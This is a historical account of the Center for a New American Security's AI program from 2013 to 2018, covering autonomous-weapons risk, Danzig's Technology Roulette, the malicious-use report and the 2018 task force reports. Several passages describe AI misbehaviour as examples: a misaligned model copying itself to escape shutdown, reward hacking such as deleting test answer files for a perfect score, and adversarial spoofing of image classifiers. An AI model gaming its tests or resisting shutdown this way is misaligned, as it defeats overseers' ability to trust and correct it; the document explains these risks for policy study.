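# The Center for a New American Security's AI program, 2017 to 2025: from military AI to frontier-model catastrophe

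## CNAS and its work on military technology before 2017

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a think tank in Washington, D.C., that studies defense and foreign policy. In July 2017, after several years of work on military robots and autonomous weapons, it opened an initiative on artificial intelligence and global security. The program later took up frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. It also took up catastrophic risk, which is the risk of harm on a very large scale, such as mass casualties or the breakdown of a critical system.

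The dates largely establish when catastrophe from frontier models joined CNAS's military agenda. Safety questions were on the agenda in 2017. Catastrophic failure became a named line of work in August 2022, when CNAS launched a project called AI Safety and Stability, and frontier models followed in 2023 and 2024. The people, grants and events behind the change, and the reasons for it, are harder to establish because the public record consists mostly of project descriptions, publications, grant pages and staff biographies. These show what people did and when, but seldom why.

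### The think tank, its staff and its donors

Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy founded CNAS in early 2007. James Miller, its first director of studies, describes its beginnings in CNAS's *In Celebration of the Mind & Ideas of Shawn Brimley*, a memorial volume for one of its first employees. CNAS had seven staff members that February. Nearly all of them were Democrats, though they wanted a bipartisan center, and they spent most of their meetings arguing about the Iraq War. By Miller's count, the people at these meetings included two future under secretaries of defense for policy (Flournoy and himself) and two future officials of slightly lower rank.

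People have continued to move between CNAS and the government. Flournoy ran the Pentagon's policy office from February 2009 to February 2012, according to Aspen Security Forum's *Michèle Flournoy*, and came back to lead CNAS from 2014 to 2017. Robert Work was CNAS's chief executive in 2013 and 2014, left to become deputy secretary of defense, and had returned as a senior counselor by March 2018. People who write CNAS papers can therefore take their ideas into Pentagon jobs, and former officials can bring the Pentagon's concerns to CNAS.

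CNAS took up AI late. *About the Center for a New American Security* (2012), a leaflet from five years after the founding, describes a team of 35 and four research areas: defense policy, military operations, Asia and the Middle East, and the security effects of climate change and scarce resources. It mentions neither AI nor robotics. CNAS's more recent *Frequently Asked Questions* lists 45 to 50 full-time employees, a budget of $13.6 million in the 2023 fiscal year and seven research programs. Three programs cover regions of the world and four cover subjects, including Technology and National Security, which came to include the AI work. CNAS takes no institutional positions, so its reports on AI express only the views of the handful of named people who wrote them.

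Governments, companies, foundations and individuals fund CNAS, which publishes a list of donors by size of gift. The list for October 2022 to September 2023 has four donors in the top band, $500,000 or more: the arms maker Northrop Grumman, an Air Force office for commercial and economic analysis, the Schwab Charitable Fund, and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the grantmaker that funded the 2022 safety project. Google's charitable arm and the Japanese embassy are one band lower. Amazon Web Services, Meta, Microsoft, Lockheed Martin and another Pentagon agency are below them, each with at least $100,000. The list doesn't include the purpose of each gift, so finding out who paid for AI research requires checking the acknowledgements in reports and the funders' own pages. Some gifts aren't tied to a subject. The Hewlett Foundation's *Center for a New American Security* page, for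 instance, records $100,000 over 24 months from May 2015 for general operating costs.

CNAS's policy is to accept gifts of $250 or more only on the condition that it keeps full control over its content. The same policy promises to spend the money in accordance with donors' wishes. These commitments are compatible if donors may choose the subject while researchers choose the conclusions. If that inference from the policy's wording is right, a donor could use a grant to put a new danger on CNAS's agenda without dictating what its researchers write about it.

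### Robotic warfare and autonomous weapons, 2013 to 2016

The first CNAS work in this line was about keeping the American military lead. In September 2013 Ben FitzGerald, Kelley Sayler and Shawn Brimley published "Game Changers", which drew on a series of Pentagon war games about new technology. They argued that rising powers and the spread of commercial technology were eroding American military superiority. Four months later Work and Brimley published "20YY: Preparing for War in the Robotic Age", a forecast of wars in which unmanned and autonomous systems would do much of the fighting.

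In CNAS's memorial volume, FitzGerald and Sayler credit "20YY" with the intellectual framework for Work's later initiatives as deputy secretary, including the "third offset", a Pentagon effort to regain a technological edge over China and Russia. They were colleagues writing a tribute to a friend, so they may overstate the paper's influence. But Work left the think tank for the Pentagon's second-highest post within months of publishing it, so the influence is easy to believe.

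Paul Scharre focused instead on what happens when such systems fail, a subject he had worked on at the Pentagon before he took it up at CNAS. He had served as an Army Ranger in Iraq and Afghanistan and then worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, where, according to Just Security's *Paul Scharre*, he helped draft several strategy documents. He also led the working group that drafted Directive 3000.09, as the legal site Lawfare noted in 2014. The directive, dated November 21, 2012, was the Pentagon's first policy on autonomy in weapons. Its stated purpose is to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning uses of force that harm people or objects the operators did not mean to target.

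On October 28, 2014, CNAS (2014) announced the Ethical Autonomy project, directed by FitzGerald, Scharre and the political scientist Michael Horowitz. Activists had formed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of 53 organizations, and governments had begun to discuss autonomous weapons at the United Nations. The project was meant to help states, activists, academics and militaries with the legal, moral and policy questions. CNAS also listed "strategic stability" among these questions, meaning a condition in which rival states have little incentive to strike first, escalate or arm in haste. The John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation funded the project.

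The early publications were primers. In February 2015, Horowitz and Scharre published *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* to settle what an autonomous weapon is before people argued about its morality. A March paper explained the phrase "meaningful human control", which had become common in the UN debate. In April, CNAS published *Autonomous Weapons at the UN* (2015), a guide for diplomats whose definitions depend on who chooses the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a person has chosen, while an autonomous weapon, once switched on, selects and engages targets that no person has specifically chosen. An autonomous weapon is human-supervised if a human operator can watch it and halt it.

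The most substantial product was *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre 2016), published in February 2016. Scharre sets aside law and ethics and compares the risk of an autonomous weapon with that of a similar weapon that waits for human approval. For Scharre, control requires that an operator can predict what the system will do in a given environment and correct it when it does something else. He defines "damage potential" as the harm a failing system could do before a person can step in. It rises with the danger of the task, the weapon's speed, ammunition and reach, and the delay before correction.

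He illustrates this with four hypothetical anti-radar weapons that have the same sensor and the same flaw, so each may mistake a friendly or civilian object for an enemy radar.

- The HARM, an existing missile, flies for about four and a half minutes toward a radar that a person has picked. It has little time to find a wrong target, and the crew can stop firing after one mistake.
- The Harpy, an existing munition that circles over a wide area, can search for more than two and a half hours. It has a better chance of finding a wrong target, though it can hit only one.
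- A hypothetical drone that asks a person before every strike has roughly the damage potential of a HARM, even though it too searches widely.
- A hypothetical drone that asks nobody could go on hitting wrong targets until it ran out of missiles.

Identical autonomous weapons run the same software, so a flaw in one is probably a flaw in all of them, and a whole fleet might make the same mistake at once. People make mistakes too, but thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way at the same time.

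Scharre thinks better testing could reduce the danger but not remove it. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that complex systems with little slack between their parts will eventually fail in ways that nobody foresaw. Perrow's classic example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A cascade of small faults took 13 seconds, and the operators needed two hours and 20 minutes to discover that a pressure valve had stuck open. Scharre advises militaries to keep a person in the loop as a fail-safe and to combine human and machine judgment wherever possible.

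The argument is careful, but it relies on analogy, and two of its four examples are imaginary. Scharre himself writes that autonomous weapons "generally do not exist". The comparison shows that autonomy can make a given failure more damaging, but not how often such failures would happen.

### Three kinds of danger

If a navy sends an armed drone to patrol a strait during a standoff with a rival, at least three different things could go wrong.

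The drone's software could mistake the mast of a fishing boat for a missile launcher, causing the drone to fire. This would be an example of brittleness, the tendency of an AI system to fail suddenly outside the conditions it was built for. Scharre cites a 2015 experiment in which image-recognition networks classified patterns resembling static or wavy lines as animals or other objects, with more than 99.6 percent confidence. The usual remedy is AI assurance, which means testing and other processes that give grounds for trusting a system to work safely and securely.

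The software could also work exactly as designed and still help start a war. The drone might spot a genuine enemy radar and fire on a day when no commander wanted a shot. The rival's automated defenses would answer, and the exchange would grow faster than officers on either side could follow. Scharre observed in 2016 that sending a fully autonomous drone on patrol might mean delegating the decision to begin hostilities. A 2015 commentary in Defense One compared the danger to the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, caused by the interaction of an automated stock sale with high-speed trading programs. Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that suspend trading, but battlefields have none, and for that reason a 2018 article in Foreign Policy warned of a "flash war". Testing the drone more thoroughly would not be enough, because the danger comes from how the two sides' systems interact. Reducing it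 requires confidence-building measures, such as notification or a shared rule of conduct, which are meant to prevent war by accident or misreading. The two navies might agree, for example, to keep armed autonomous craft out of the strait.

The navy could also face an emergency that involves no drone or rival. In this scenario, it plans its patrols with a general-purpose AI model, the kind that also writes software and answers questions for civilians, and has connected the model to its networks. The model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues something other than what its developers and users intend. By the time the officers notice and try to shut it down, it has copied itself to other computers, and they cannot stop it. This is loss of control in the strong sense, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. An AI company could face the same emergency in its own data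 center with no weapons nearby, so proposals for preventing it extend beyond the military. They include compute governance, which means steering AI development through control or oversight of the chips and data centers it needs.

Competition can worsen all three dangers. Competitors that fear falling behind may cut their safety work, a pattern that people in the field call a race to the bottom on safety.

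CNAS texts use the same words for different dangers. In his 2016 report, Scharre calls any failure of an autonomous system a "loss of effective control", and his examples of autonomous systems include toasters and thermostats. He also uses "catastrophic" for a fleet of weapons that attacks its own side. Neither term is enough to show that a CNAS author had an unstoppable general-purpose model in mind.

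### How to date the change

Four kinds of evidence would show that this last danger had joined the agenda.

- A stated line of work. CNAS describes a project in public and lists the danger among its subjects. Such a description usually has a clear date, but it costs little to write and may promise more than the staff deliver.
- A grant. A funder's page typically gives a sum, a date and a purpose. It cannot show whether the money created an interest or rewarded one that researchers already had.
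- A staff post. Somebody's job is to work on the problem, and the title or biography makes that plain.
- A report. A publication devoted to the danger is the best proof that work took place, though it may appear a year or more after the decision to begin.

The 2016 report mentions general-purpose AI only in passing. After saying that autonomous systems lack common sense, Scharre adds a footnote about artificial general intelligence, a still hypothetical kind of AI that could adapt to novel situations. He writes that such AI would introduce "other potentially more serious challenges" and refers the reader to *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the subject. Scharre therefore knew the argument at least seventeen months before the 2017 initiative opened. But Ethical Autonomy, the project MacArthur funded, was about weapons, Scharre directed an initiative on the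 future of warfare, and his report gave general-purpose AI two sentences and a reference.

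## The 2017 AI initiative and its early questions about safety

On July 25, 2017, CNAS launched a dedicated AI project, the Artificial Intelligence and Global Security Initiative. Urwitz (2017) wrote in *CNAS Launches Artificial Intelligence and Global Security Initiative* that it would study how AI might change the character of conflict, shift power and alter what power consists of. Scharre, by then the director of CNAS's technology program, would lead the initiative. He compared AI to an industrial revolution and promised recommendations to help policymakers "cope with the changes ahead".

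Urwitz named only one other researcher, Gregory Allen, an adjunct fellow who had just finished a report on AI and national security with Taniel Chan for Harvard's Belfer Center. According to CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security Reading List*, Allen wrote about AI for CNN that autumn, argued in The Hill for congressional hearings on AI weapons, and published an article with Elsa Kania in Foreign Policy about China's plans.

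Urwitz's announcement did not mention safety, accidents or catastrophe, but it was only a few paragraphs long, and CNAS laid out the initiative's questions more fully elsewhere.

### The research agenda

CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security Initiative Research Agenda* has 30 entries under five headings.

- **Shifting power dynamics** (seven entries). CNAS asks which countries, companies and armed groups AI would strengthen, and how fast the technology would spread. It also asks which resources might gain value, as coal, steel and oil did in earlier industrial revolutions. Its example is large datasets for training.
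- **The character of conflict** (eight entries). These concern who would fight, by what means and for what aims, and whether armies would need different structures, recruits, laws and ethics.
- **Crisis stability** (four entries). AI might tempt states to strike first in a crisis, or make a war harder to limit once it had begun.
- **AI safety** (six entries).
- **Prospects for cooperation** (five entries). CNAS asks what would lead rivals to cooperate, how they would react to a shock such as an accident, and which harms a country could avoid by acting alone.

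CNAS also justified the initiative partly on safety grounds. In its introduction to the agenda, CNAS mentions "control problems" among the weaknesses of existing AI and warns that an arms race without concern for safety would harm everyone.

In the first AI safety entry, CNAS asks how worries over AI safety and control "apply to national security applications of AI", such as malware, cyber defenses and military robotics. It treats the worries as already familiar and asks whether military and intelligence uses make them more or less serious. The second entry is about enemies who manipulate a system, for instance by showing it images designed to fool it or by adding false examples to the data it learns from. In another entry, CNAS asks whether some security users of AI have stronger reasons than others to take safety seriously.

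CNAS also asks how likely a race to the bottom is "in safety for security applications of AI", how competitors would respond to one another's approach to safety, and whether safety requires cooperation. Suppose two rival states are each developing software that protects military networks by cutting off suspicious traffic. Each would like another year of testing, but a state that waits will have weaker defenses in the meantime. Both may therefore install software they don't fully trust, even though both would be better off if both waited. Companies competing to build the most capable general-purpose model could face the same incentives, but CNAS limited its question to security applications.

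The remaining two entries are broader. One concerns what regulation could prevent the misuse of AI, and the other how culture and geopolitics affect the desire for safety and accuracy. Neither mentions military uses, and a researcher could have interpreted either one broadly enough to cover a general-purpose system. Still, none of the six addresses what would happen if people could no longer stop an AI system; the closest is the word "control" in the first entry.

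CNAS knew in 2017 that researchers were arguing about hypothetical successors to the AI systems of the time, though its agenda could not fairly be expected to discuss models like today's, which did not exist. Among noteworthy works by outsiders, its reading list includes "Protecting Against AI's Existential Threat", an October 2017 newspaper article by Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei; "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by Amodei and others; and a survey of experts on when AI would exceed human performance. CNAS described the initiative's own task more narrowly, as examining "the security dimensions of AI safety". Judging by their titles, half of the twelve publications that the list credits to CNAS authors are about China or the contest to lead in AI, and none has "safety" in its title.

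### The summit of November 1, 2017

The all-day conference that Urwitz had promised took place in Washington that autumn. The program in CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security Summit* (2017) opens with keynotes by Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, and Eric Schmidt, the executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Schmidt also chaired a board that advised the Pentagon on innovation. Mary Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who directed a laboratory on humans and autonomy at Duke University, gave the closing keynote. The sessions in between covered safety and cybersecurity, people working with machines, and policy.

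CNAS chose Amodei, then a research scientist at OpenAI who had just warned in print of an existential threat, to open the safety session. His assigned subject was the future of AI safety and cybersecurity, and the other opening speaker, the computer scientist Kathleen Fisher, covered cybersecurity. They then joined a panel with Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the University of Bath, and Amir Husain, whose company SparkCognition was one of the summit's four sponsors. Jack Clark, OpenAI's strategy and communications director, spoke in the policy session. His biography for a U.S. House of Representatives (2018) hearing lists a 2017 CNAS talk on AI and "dual-use", meaning technology with both civilian and military uses.

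The audience raised long-run danger in Schmidt's session. Scharre, who interviewed Schmidt on stage, had asked about competitive advantage, the Pentagon's progress and China before opening the floor, according to the transcript, CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017). Schmidt summarized China's official strategy as catching up by 2020, being better than the United States by 2025 and dominating the AI industries by 2030. He wanted America to respond with research money, a national strategy and looser immigration rules for scientists.

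Schmidt had proposed that computers take over the long hours of watching that soldiers do. In the first question from the floor, Bryson asked whether a single vision system might become a single point of failure. Someone could hack it, she said, whereas thousands of soldiers would presumably speak up if something odd was going on. Scharre had made much the same point in 2016 about fleets of identical weapons. Schmidt agreed that a hacked tool would be worse than no tool, and that a human should be in the loop for any use of force. He regarded the rest as "straightforward engineering problems".

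A State Department official, Geoff Odlum, then asked whether technology companies would accept limits meant to prevent an AI arms race. Schmidt replied that he worried about premature regulation and didn't yet know what anyone would regulate. Scharre then asked whether the United States should keep some parts of the technology from others. Schmidt doubted that it could, because the mathematics was widely understood and AI had no equivalent of fissile material, which governments can restrict. His objection is relevant to later proposals on compute governance, which treat advanced chips as something governments can restrict.

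The next questioner brought up Elon Musk's warning that AI would be a disaster for human beings, and asked about a future in which rival superintelligences confront each other. Schmidt said the scenario belonged in "the movie department". He said that existing systems were good at imprecise pattern matching, and that some people thought superintelligence would come eventually, but it would certainly not come in the next few years. He added that Musk was not "right at all" and that AI would probably lead to less conflict. The next question was about Alphabet's own interests as a power in world politics, and no one raised superintelligence again.

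Bryson came away alarmed for other reasons. In a blog post the following March, *Don't be evil don't be brittle*, Bryson (2018) wrote that nobody at this "global security" summit had shown any awareness of the wider world. She recalled that China was the only other country "really mentioned", and that speakers treated it as an abstract competitor rather than a people with their own needs. She was most frightened to hear Schmidt, and then an American general, argue for replacing people with AI. This is one critic's recollection, and it may be too sweeping about the wider world, since an official from the UN's disarmament research institute sat on the policy panel. The transcript of the Schmidt session largely supports her account of how speakers discussed China.

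### Richard Danzig and "Technology Roulette"

In August 2017, the month after the initiative opened, Open Philanthropy recommended a $260,000 grant to CNAS for a separate project by Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy. Danzig had drafted a manuscript about the risks that advanced technology posed for the U.S. government, including risks from biology, cyberspace and AI. The grant would pay for him to revise and publish it, hold a workshop and give about four speeches to military and intelligence officials. Helen Toner examined the proposal as Open Philanthropy's grant investigator.

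Open Philanthropy said it made the award because it broadly shared Danzig's concerns, in particular his belief that national security officials should spend more time on emergent risks and on accidents with increasingly sophisticated technology. It also thought his experience made him "a particularly good person to spread this type of message" among those officials. It filed the award under global catastrophic risks, the heading it also used for pandemics and advanced AI.

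In this case the interest clearly predated the funding, because the manuscript already existed when the grant was made. Open Philanthropy paid for an argument Danzig had already worked out and for a way to present it to people in government. CNAS staff reviewed the page before publication, so both sides had accepted its description.

CNAS published Danzig's report, *Technology Roulette*, on May 30, 2018. Danzig accepts that the American military has good reasons to pursue technological superiority, but he argues that superiority is not the same as security because it can deter attacks but not accidents. New technologies also spread soon after their invention, often to militaries with lower safety standards and less money for safety, and each new user adds to the ways complex systems can interact and fail. America's success in the race therefore tends to increase the risk that someone, including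 the United States, will lose control of what they have built. Danzig sees no way to remove this risk, but he wants the Pentagon to plan for accidents as seriously as for attacks, design systems whose failures do less damage, and work with its opponents on shared controls, reporting systems, contingency plans and treaties.

Danzig uses "loss of control" to mean accidents, unforeseen effects and sabotage, and his examples of what might escape include pathogens, computer viruses and radiation as well as AI systems. Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018), based on an interview with him, describes a hostile military AI as an extreme case and simple error as far more likely. "Error is as important as malevolence," Danzig said. But in the same interview he came close to describing loss of control in the strong sense when he contrasted AI and gene editing with nuclear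 weapons, which cannot copy themselves or change the code that controls them.

Danzig also disagreed with Scharre's 2016 advice to keep a person in the loop as a fail-safe, considering it of "little and declining benefit". Breaking Defense explains that modern commanders seldom see the enemy themselves and base their decisions on data that computers have collected and combined. If a cybersecurity system wrongly traces an attack on the American power grid to Russia when North Korea was responsible, an official still decides whether to retaliate, but against the wrong country. The two positions are partly compatible, because human operators can stop a weapon from repeating an error they can see but are little help when the error is in the information on the screen.

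Danzig writes that nobody can reliably estimate how much the risk will grow, so he bases his forecast on experience with nuclear weapons, aviation and digital information systems. That experience makes it very plausible that militaries will have accidents with AI, but it doesn't show how often they will happen or how bad they will be, so it can't establish that any would be catastrophic.

Danzig's proposals were practical. He reprinted a checklist that Jason Matheny, the director of the intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, used before starting a new program. It includes questions about how soon a rival or a terrorist group could turn the technology into a weapon, whether the United States would regret developing it if somebody stole it, and how foreign intelligence services might misread the program.

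Scharre hosted the launch of *Technology Roulette* at CNAS on June 4, 2018. The event page lists among the speakers an IARPA program manager, an office director from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and James Cartwright, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Open Philanthropy had hoped Danzig would reach people like these. In September, it renewed and increased its support with $400,352, again under global catastrophic risks but with a different investigator, Claire Zabel. Danzig was to continue presenting his ideas to American officials and also present them to national security leaders abroad. He also gave a talk on the report at the University of Oxford.

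### The report on malicious uses of AI

Between the summit and Danzig's report, Scharre and Allen co-authored *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), which examined how criminals, terrorists and governments might deliberately use AI to do harm. The report began with a workshop at Oxford in February 2017, five months before CNAS opened its initiative. It lists its 26 authors in order of contribution, with Scharre eighth and Allen thirteenth, so CNAS contributed to the work but did not lead it.

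The Centre for the Governance of AI's page on the report credits researchers from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group), CNAS, and nine other institutions it does not name. The University of Cambridge's announcement described CNAS as a "bipartisan national security think-tank". The Oxford and Cambridge institutes studied dangers to humanity as a whole, so CNAS researchers were now writing with people whose main subject was catastrophe.

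The report is mostly about near-term dangers. Brundage and colleagues limited their scope to technology that existed or was plausible within five years. They expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper and more common, enable new ones, and make attacks more precise and harder to trace. Their examples include automated hacking, fraudulent emails tailored to each victim, swarms of small drones and propaganda aimed at particular people. They recommended, among other things, that researchers assess the risks of some work before publishing it and that policymakers work closely with technical experts.

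Brundage and colleagues also left out two of the dangers that CNAS had put on its own agenda: a race to the bottom on AI safety, and wars that spiral out of control because of ever-faster autonomous weapons. They considered these threats "real, important, and urgent", but their subject was intentional harm, and in both cases competitors cause the harm without intending it.

The report looks further ahead in a few places. Early on, it cites a survey in which most AI researchers thought AI would more likely than not exceed human performance at every task surveyed within fifty years, but it leaves the implications mostly outside its scope. A later chapter considers the balance between attackers and defenders more than five years out. The conclusion describes possible future systems that are highly capable, need little expertise to operate and will pursue whatever goal their user sets. Depending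 on who gives the orders, such systems might cause "unprecedented types and scales of damage", and the report urges people to begin preparing before they exist. Two CNAS researchers had thus signed a warning of catastrophe from broadly capable AI, specifically from people misusing AI that obeys them. The warning takes up one paragraph of a 100-page report that acknowledges many disagreements among its authors.

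### Whether catastrophe was on the initiative's own agenda

The initiative's stated subjects included war, under crisis stability, but not catastrophe from AI itself. A war that AI helped to start could be a catastrophe, but it would be a danger between states, which a defense think tank would study in any case. Danzig's project, which had a separate funder and a manuscript already in draft, dealt much more with the idea that the people who build a technology may lose control of it.

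The two efforts involved some of the same people. Scharre hosted Danzig's launch, and in February 2018 he recorded a CNAS podcast with Toner and Clark, *Artificial Intelligence's Transformative Effects on Society*, about AI's main benefits and risks for national security. Toner had investigated Danzig's first grant, and she and Clark both co-wrote the malicious-use report. By April, Clark had also joined CNAS's new task force on AI. Scharre was therefore in regular contact with people who worked on the larger dangers of AI. They may have influenced him, but he already knew of the argument, since he had cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2016.

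Even Danzig's project did not yet reflect the later concern with frontier models. Its funder listed it under "global catastrophic risks," but its subject was accidents with many technologies, and Danzig expected military and intelligence officials, not the staff of an AI company, to lose control.

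## The task force and the stability project, 2018 to 2021

On March 15, 2018, four and a half months after the summit, CNAS (2018) announced the Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and National Security, a group of outsiders who would advise its AI researchers. The task force was part of the 2017 initiative, and its members were to spend 18 months studying how the United States should respond to the security challenges of AI.

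### Members, partner and aims

Robert Work chaired the task force with Andrew Moore, the Carnegie Mellon dean who had given a keynote at the summit. Sarah Sewall, a former under secretary of state, later became a co-chair. Scharre was the executive director and Horowitz the research director.

The 14 other members included Tom Arseneault of the arms maker BAE Systems, Greg Akers of Cisco and Chris Heinz of PNC Bank. Flournoy, CNAS's co-founder, had moved to the consulting firm WestExec Advisors. Mary Cummings, Edward Felten, Kathleen Fisher and Lynne Parker were university researchers. Terah Lyons came from the Partnership on AI, which technology companies had founded to discuss responsible practice, and Tim Hwang came from an AI ethics initiative at Harvard and MIT. Shivon Zilis worked for OpenAI and Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company.

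Once Jack Clark joined that spring, the task force had two members from OpenAI, a laboratory that openly aimed to build general AI. None of its initial members came from the Oxford and Cambridge institutes that had just worked with Scharre and Allen on malicious uses of AI.

SparkCognition, the Texas software company that had helped sponsor the summit, was CNAS's partner in the project, and its founder, Amir Husain, was a member of the task force. According to CNAS's *Transcript* (2018) of the launch-day press briefing, Husain named Boeing and Honeywell among his customers and mentioned a project to help the Air Force make decisions with AI. He also complained that NATO took five to seven years to buy anything. One of the task force's aims was to persuade the government to buy AI faster, and Husain's company stood to gain if it succeeded. That is a reason to read the task force's advice on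 buying with some care, though it doesn't show that Husain shaped the advice.

Scharre listed five aims at the briefing. The United States should remain a leader in AI research, and its government should have the contracts, tools and staff to use what American companies invent. It should prepare for malicious uses, which Scharre illustrated with Russian bots on Twitter and the Islamic State's homemade drones. Its own security uses of AI should be "safe, responsible, robust, and transparent". The country should also stay competitive as AI changes the economy.

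For Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, safe AI meant AI that would operate within the laws of armed conflict. He wanted to keep humans "in the loop" and worried that competitors might not.

He also compared AI to the space race and suggested a national AI agency. A reporter asked whether the United States was ahead of China, as the head of DARPA had recently said. Work replied that he would never approach a competition that way, and that the country should act as though the two were even. He denied that this was an arms race, but called China the "pacing competitor". His attitude is a sensible guard against complacency, but it is also close to the belief behind a race to the bottom on safety, since competitors who constantly feel about to fall behind have a reason to hurry.

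### A reporter's question about disaster

Near the end of the briefing, Daniel Cebul of Defense News said Eric Schmidt had told the Munich Security Conference that the world was one to two decades from an "A.I. movie death scenario". Cebul asked how much control people really had over the technology and what the task force could do to ensure responsible development.

Cebul was paraphrasing Schmidt, whose own words may have been milder. They don't necessarily contradict what Schmidt said at CNAS's summit, where he had ruled out superintelligence only for the next few years.

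When Cebul asked whether people would keep control of future AI, Scharre answered by describing the faults of existing systems. He said they can be brittle, learn the wrong thing and have biases, and that an adversary can spoof some of them with false data. He gave the example of software that helps airport staff screen baggage, and said that if the government knows attackers can fool image recognition, it has to build in safeguards.

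Scharre's few sentences at the press briefing are weak evidence of what he believed. The moderator had just asked for short answers, and Cebul had also asked what the task force would produce, which took up more of Scharre's reply. But Scharre already knew the more far-reaching argument from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and when a reporter raised it in public, he turned to problems that a government agency could address. Work added only that he hoped for recommendations on making AI contribute to national security rather than threaten it.

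On the second question, Scharre said that the members would mainly inform CNAS's own research and might never write anything together. CNAS had sought people with different views and did not intend to make them agree on a list of recommendations. Reports by CNAS staff are therefore the best guide to the work of these years.

### The primer of June 2018

On June 19, 2018, CNAS published the first of them, *Artificial Intelligence*, which Scharre and Horowitz wrote as an introduction for policymakers. In the preface, Work says that science fiction since the 1927 film *Metropolis* has spread fears that machines will enslave or kill people. He adds the newer fear that machines will take people's jobs, and asks readers to weigh these fears against the good that AI could do. He then discusses military power. His list of topics for the task force keeps four of the five aims from March and drops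 the economic one.

Scharre and Horowitz distinguished "narrow" AI, whose expertise is confined to one domain, from hypothetical "general" AI that could apply its expertise more broadly. They considered all existing systems narrow. DeepMind's AlphaZero program could learn chess, Go or the Japanese game shogi, but needed a separately trained version for each game. Scharre and Horowitz saw some progress toward broader abilities, though, in a single system that DeepMind had trained in February 2018 to perform 30 tasks in a simulated environment. Practice at some tasks helped it with others.

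They give no date for general AI. They write that the AI revolution "will take decades to unfold", but they mean the spread of AI through economies and armed forces, which could take that long even if AI stayed narrow. They call the future "highly uncertain" and say that progress toward more general systems and progress on safety will decide it.

The long section on safety draws on technical research. It begins with brittleness and the difficulty of predicting or explaining what a complex system does. Scharre and Horowitz then turn to systems that pursue the wrong goal. Their example is a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because its designers didn't make avoiding this part of its goal. It comes from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper by Dario Amodei and others that was on CNAS's 2017 reading list.

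A system can also meet its stated goal in a way its designers didn't intend, which researchers call reward hacking. One program learned to pause Tetris before the last brick fell so that it could never lose. Another deleted the files containing the correct answers to its test and received a perfect score.

Scharre and Horowitz apply both problems to national security. Suppose a military gives a program the goal of keeping malware off its network. The program could learn that people are a major source of malware and lock them out, or it could take a computer offline so that nothing can infect it. Either step would achieve the goal but defeat its purpose. AI safety researchers call this misalignment, although Scharre and Horowitz don't use the word. By mid-2018, CNAS authors had adopted one of the field's central ideas and applied it to narrow systems with limited power to do harm.

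Their other examples concern systems that interact with one another or with enemies. In 2011 two pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other and drove the price of a biology textbook above $23 million. A year later faulty trading software made 4 million erroneous trades in 45 minutes and cost Knight Capital $460 million. Researchers had used a few stickers to make an image classifier read a stop sign as a 45-mile-per-hour sign, and had gotten another classifier to identify a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle. An attacker without the target's code can watch how it classifies images, train an imitation of it, and look for inputs that fool the imitation. Those inputs often fool the original too.

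Scharre and Horowitz predict that militaries will use such systems anyway, just as everyone uses computers that hackers can break into. They want people to supervise AI while it operates and to halt or change it when conditions shift. They admit that in cyberspace, harm might occur before anyone could react. But they don't describe any system that copies itself or resists being shut down, so their remedy depends on people being able to stop a failure if they notice it in time.

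They briefly warn that a world in which AI's performance outpaced its safety "could be quite hazardous" if nations raced to field systems prone to accidents or subversion. They ask the government to spend more on AI safety, so that systems in national security settings will be robust, reliable and explainable.

### The two reports of July 2018

CNAS published *Artificial Intelligence and International Security* on July 10, 2018. In it, Horowitz, Scharre and four colleagues survey how governments could use AI, from hacking and propaganda to border control and tracking criminal money. They make one recommendation on safety. Because many current methods have serious weaknesses, they say, the government should make safety and resistance to manipulation key parts of its effort and have AI tools tested before use by "red teams", which play the attacker to find weaknesses.

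Much of the rest concerns society at large. The six authors offer several scenarios for a national economy after a wave of automation, including a "dire" one of mass unemployment. They also fear an "end of truth", in which forged recordings are so convincing that genuine ones no longer prove anything, and they expect forgeries to fool untrained people in less than five years. The report does not discuss general AI. The closest it comes to loss of control is a remark that automation might speed up combat until humans have less control over the conduct of war. Scharre had described this danger, which arises when both sides have fast weapons, in 2016.

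The last report in the series, *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, came out on July 25, 2018. Horowitz, Kania, Allen and Scharre suggest that a country's power in AI will come from large stores of the right data, skilled people, computing power, and companies and agencies that can put the technology to use. They also study China, India and Russia, and conclude that the United States lacks an effective national strategy.

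The 2017 agenda had covered safety in security applications. In this report, Horowitz and his CNAS colleagues widened the idea of a race to the bottom, warning that "countries and companies" might put safety aside in order to be first, and that accidents could follow in the commercial sector as well as the military one. A private laboratory that rushed out an unsafe product would fit this description. However, they gave the point only a few sentences and didn't say how bad the accidents might be.

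One of the report's eleven recommendations is about safety. It repeats the earlier calls for more research money and red teams, and also calls for international norms for safe use and a research plan that covers AI safety. Another recommendation urges the government to "rapidly integrate" AI tools into its work. The report doesn't discuss how much speed the country should give up for testing if its rivals won't wait.

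In 2018, Horowitz and colleagues observed that training an advanced AI system takes a great deal of computing power, while running the finished system may take far less. A country or company that could never have trained the system might still use it if whoever trained it released it. Control over who gets a powerful system would then depend heavily on the few who can afford to train one. This observation became more relevant later because compute governance relies on the same fact. In 2018, they applied it to the balance of power between countries and proposed no limits on training for the sake of safety.

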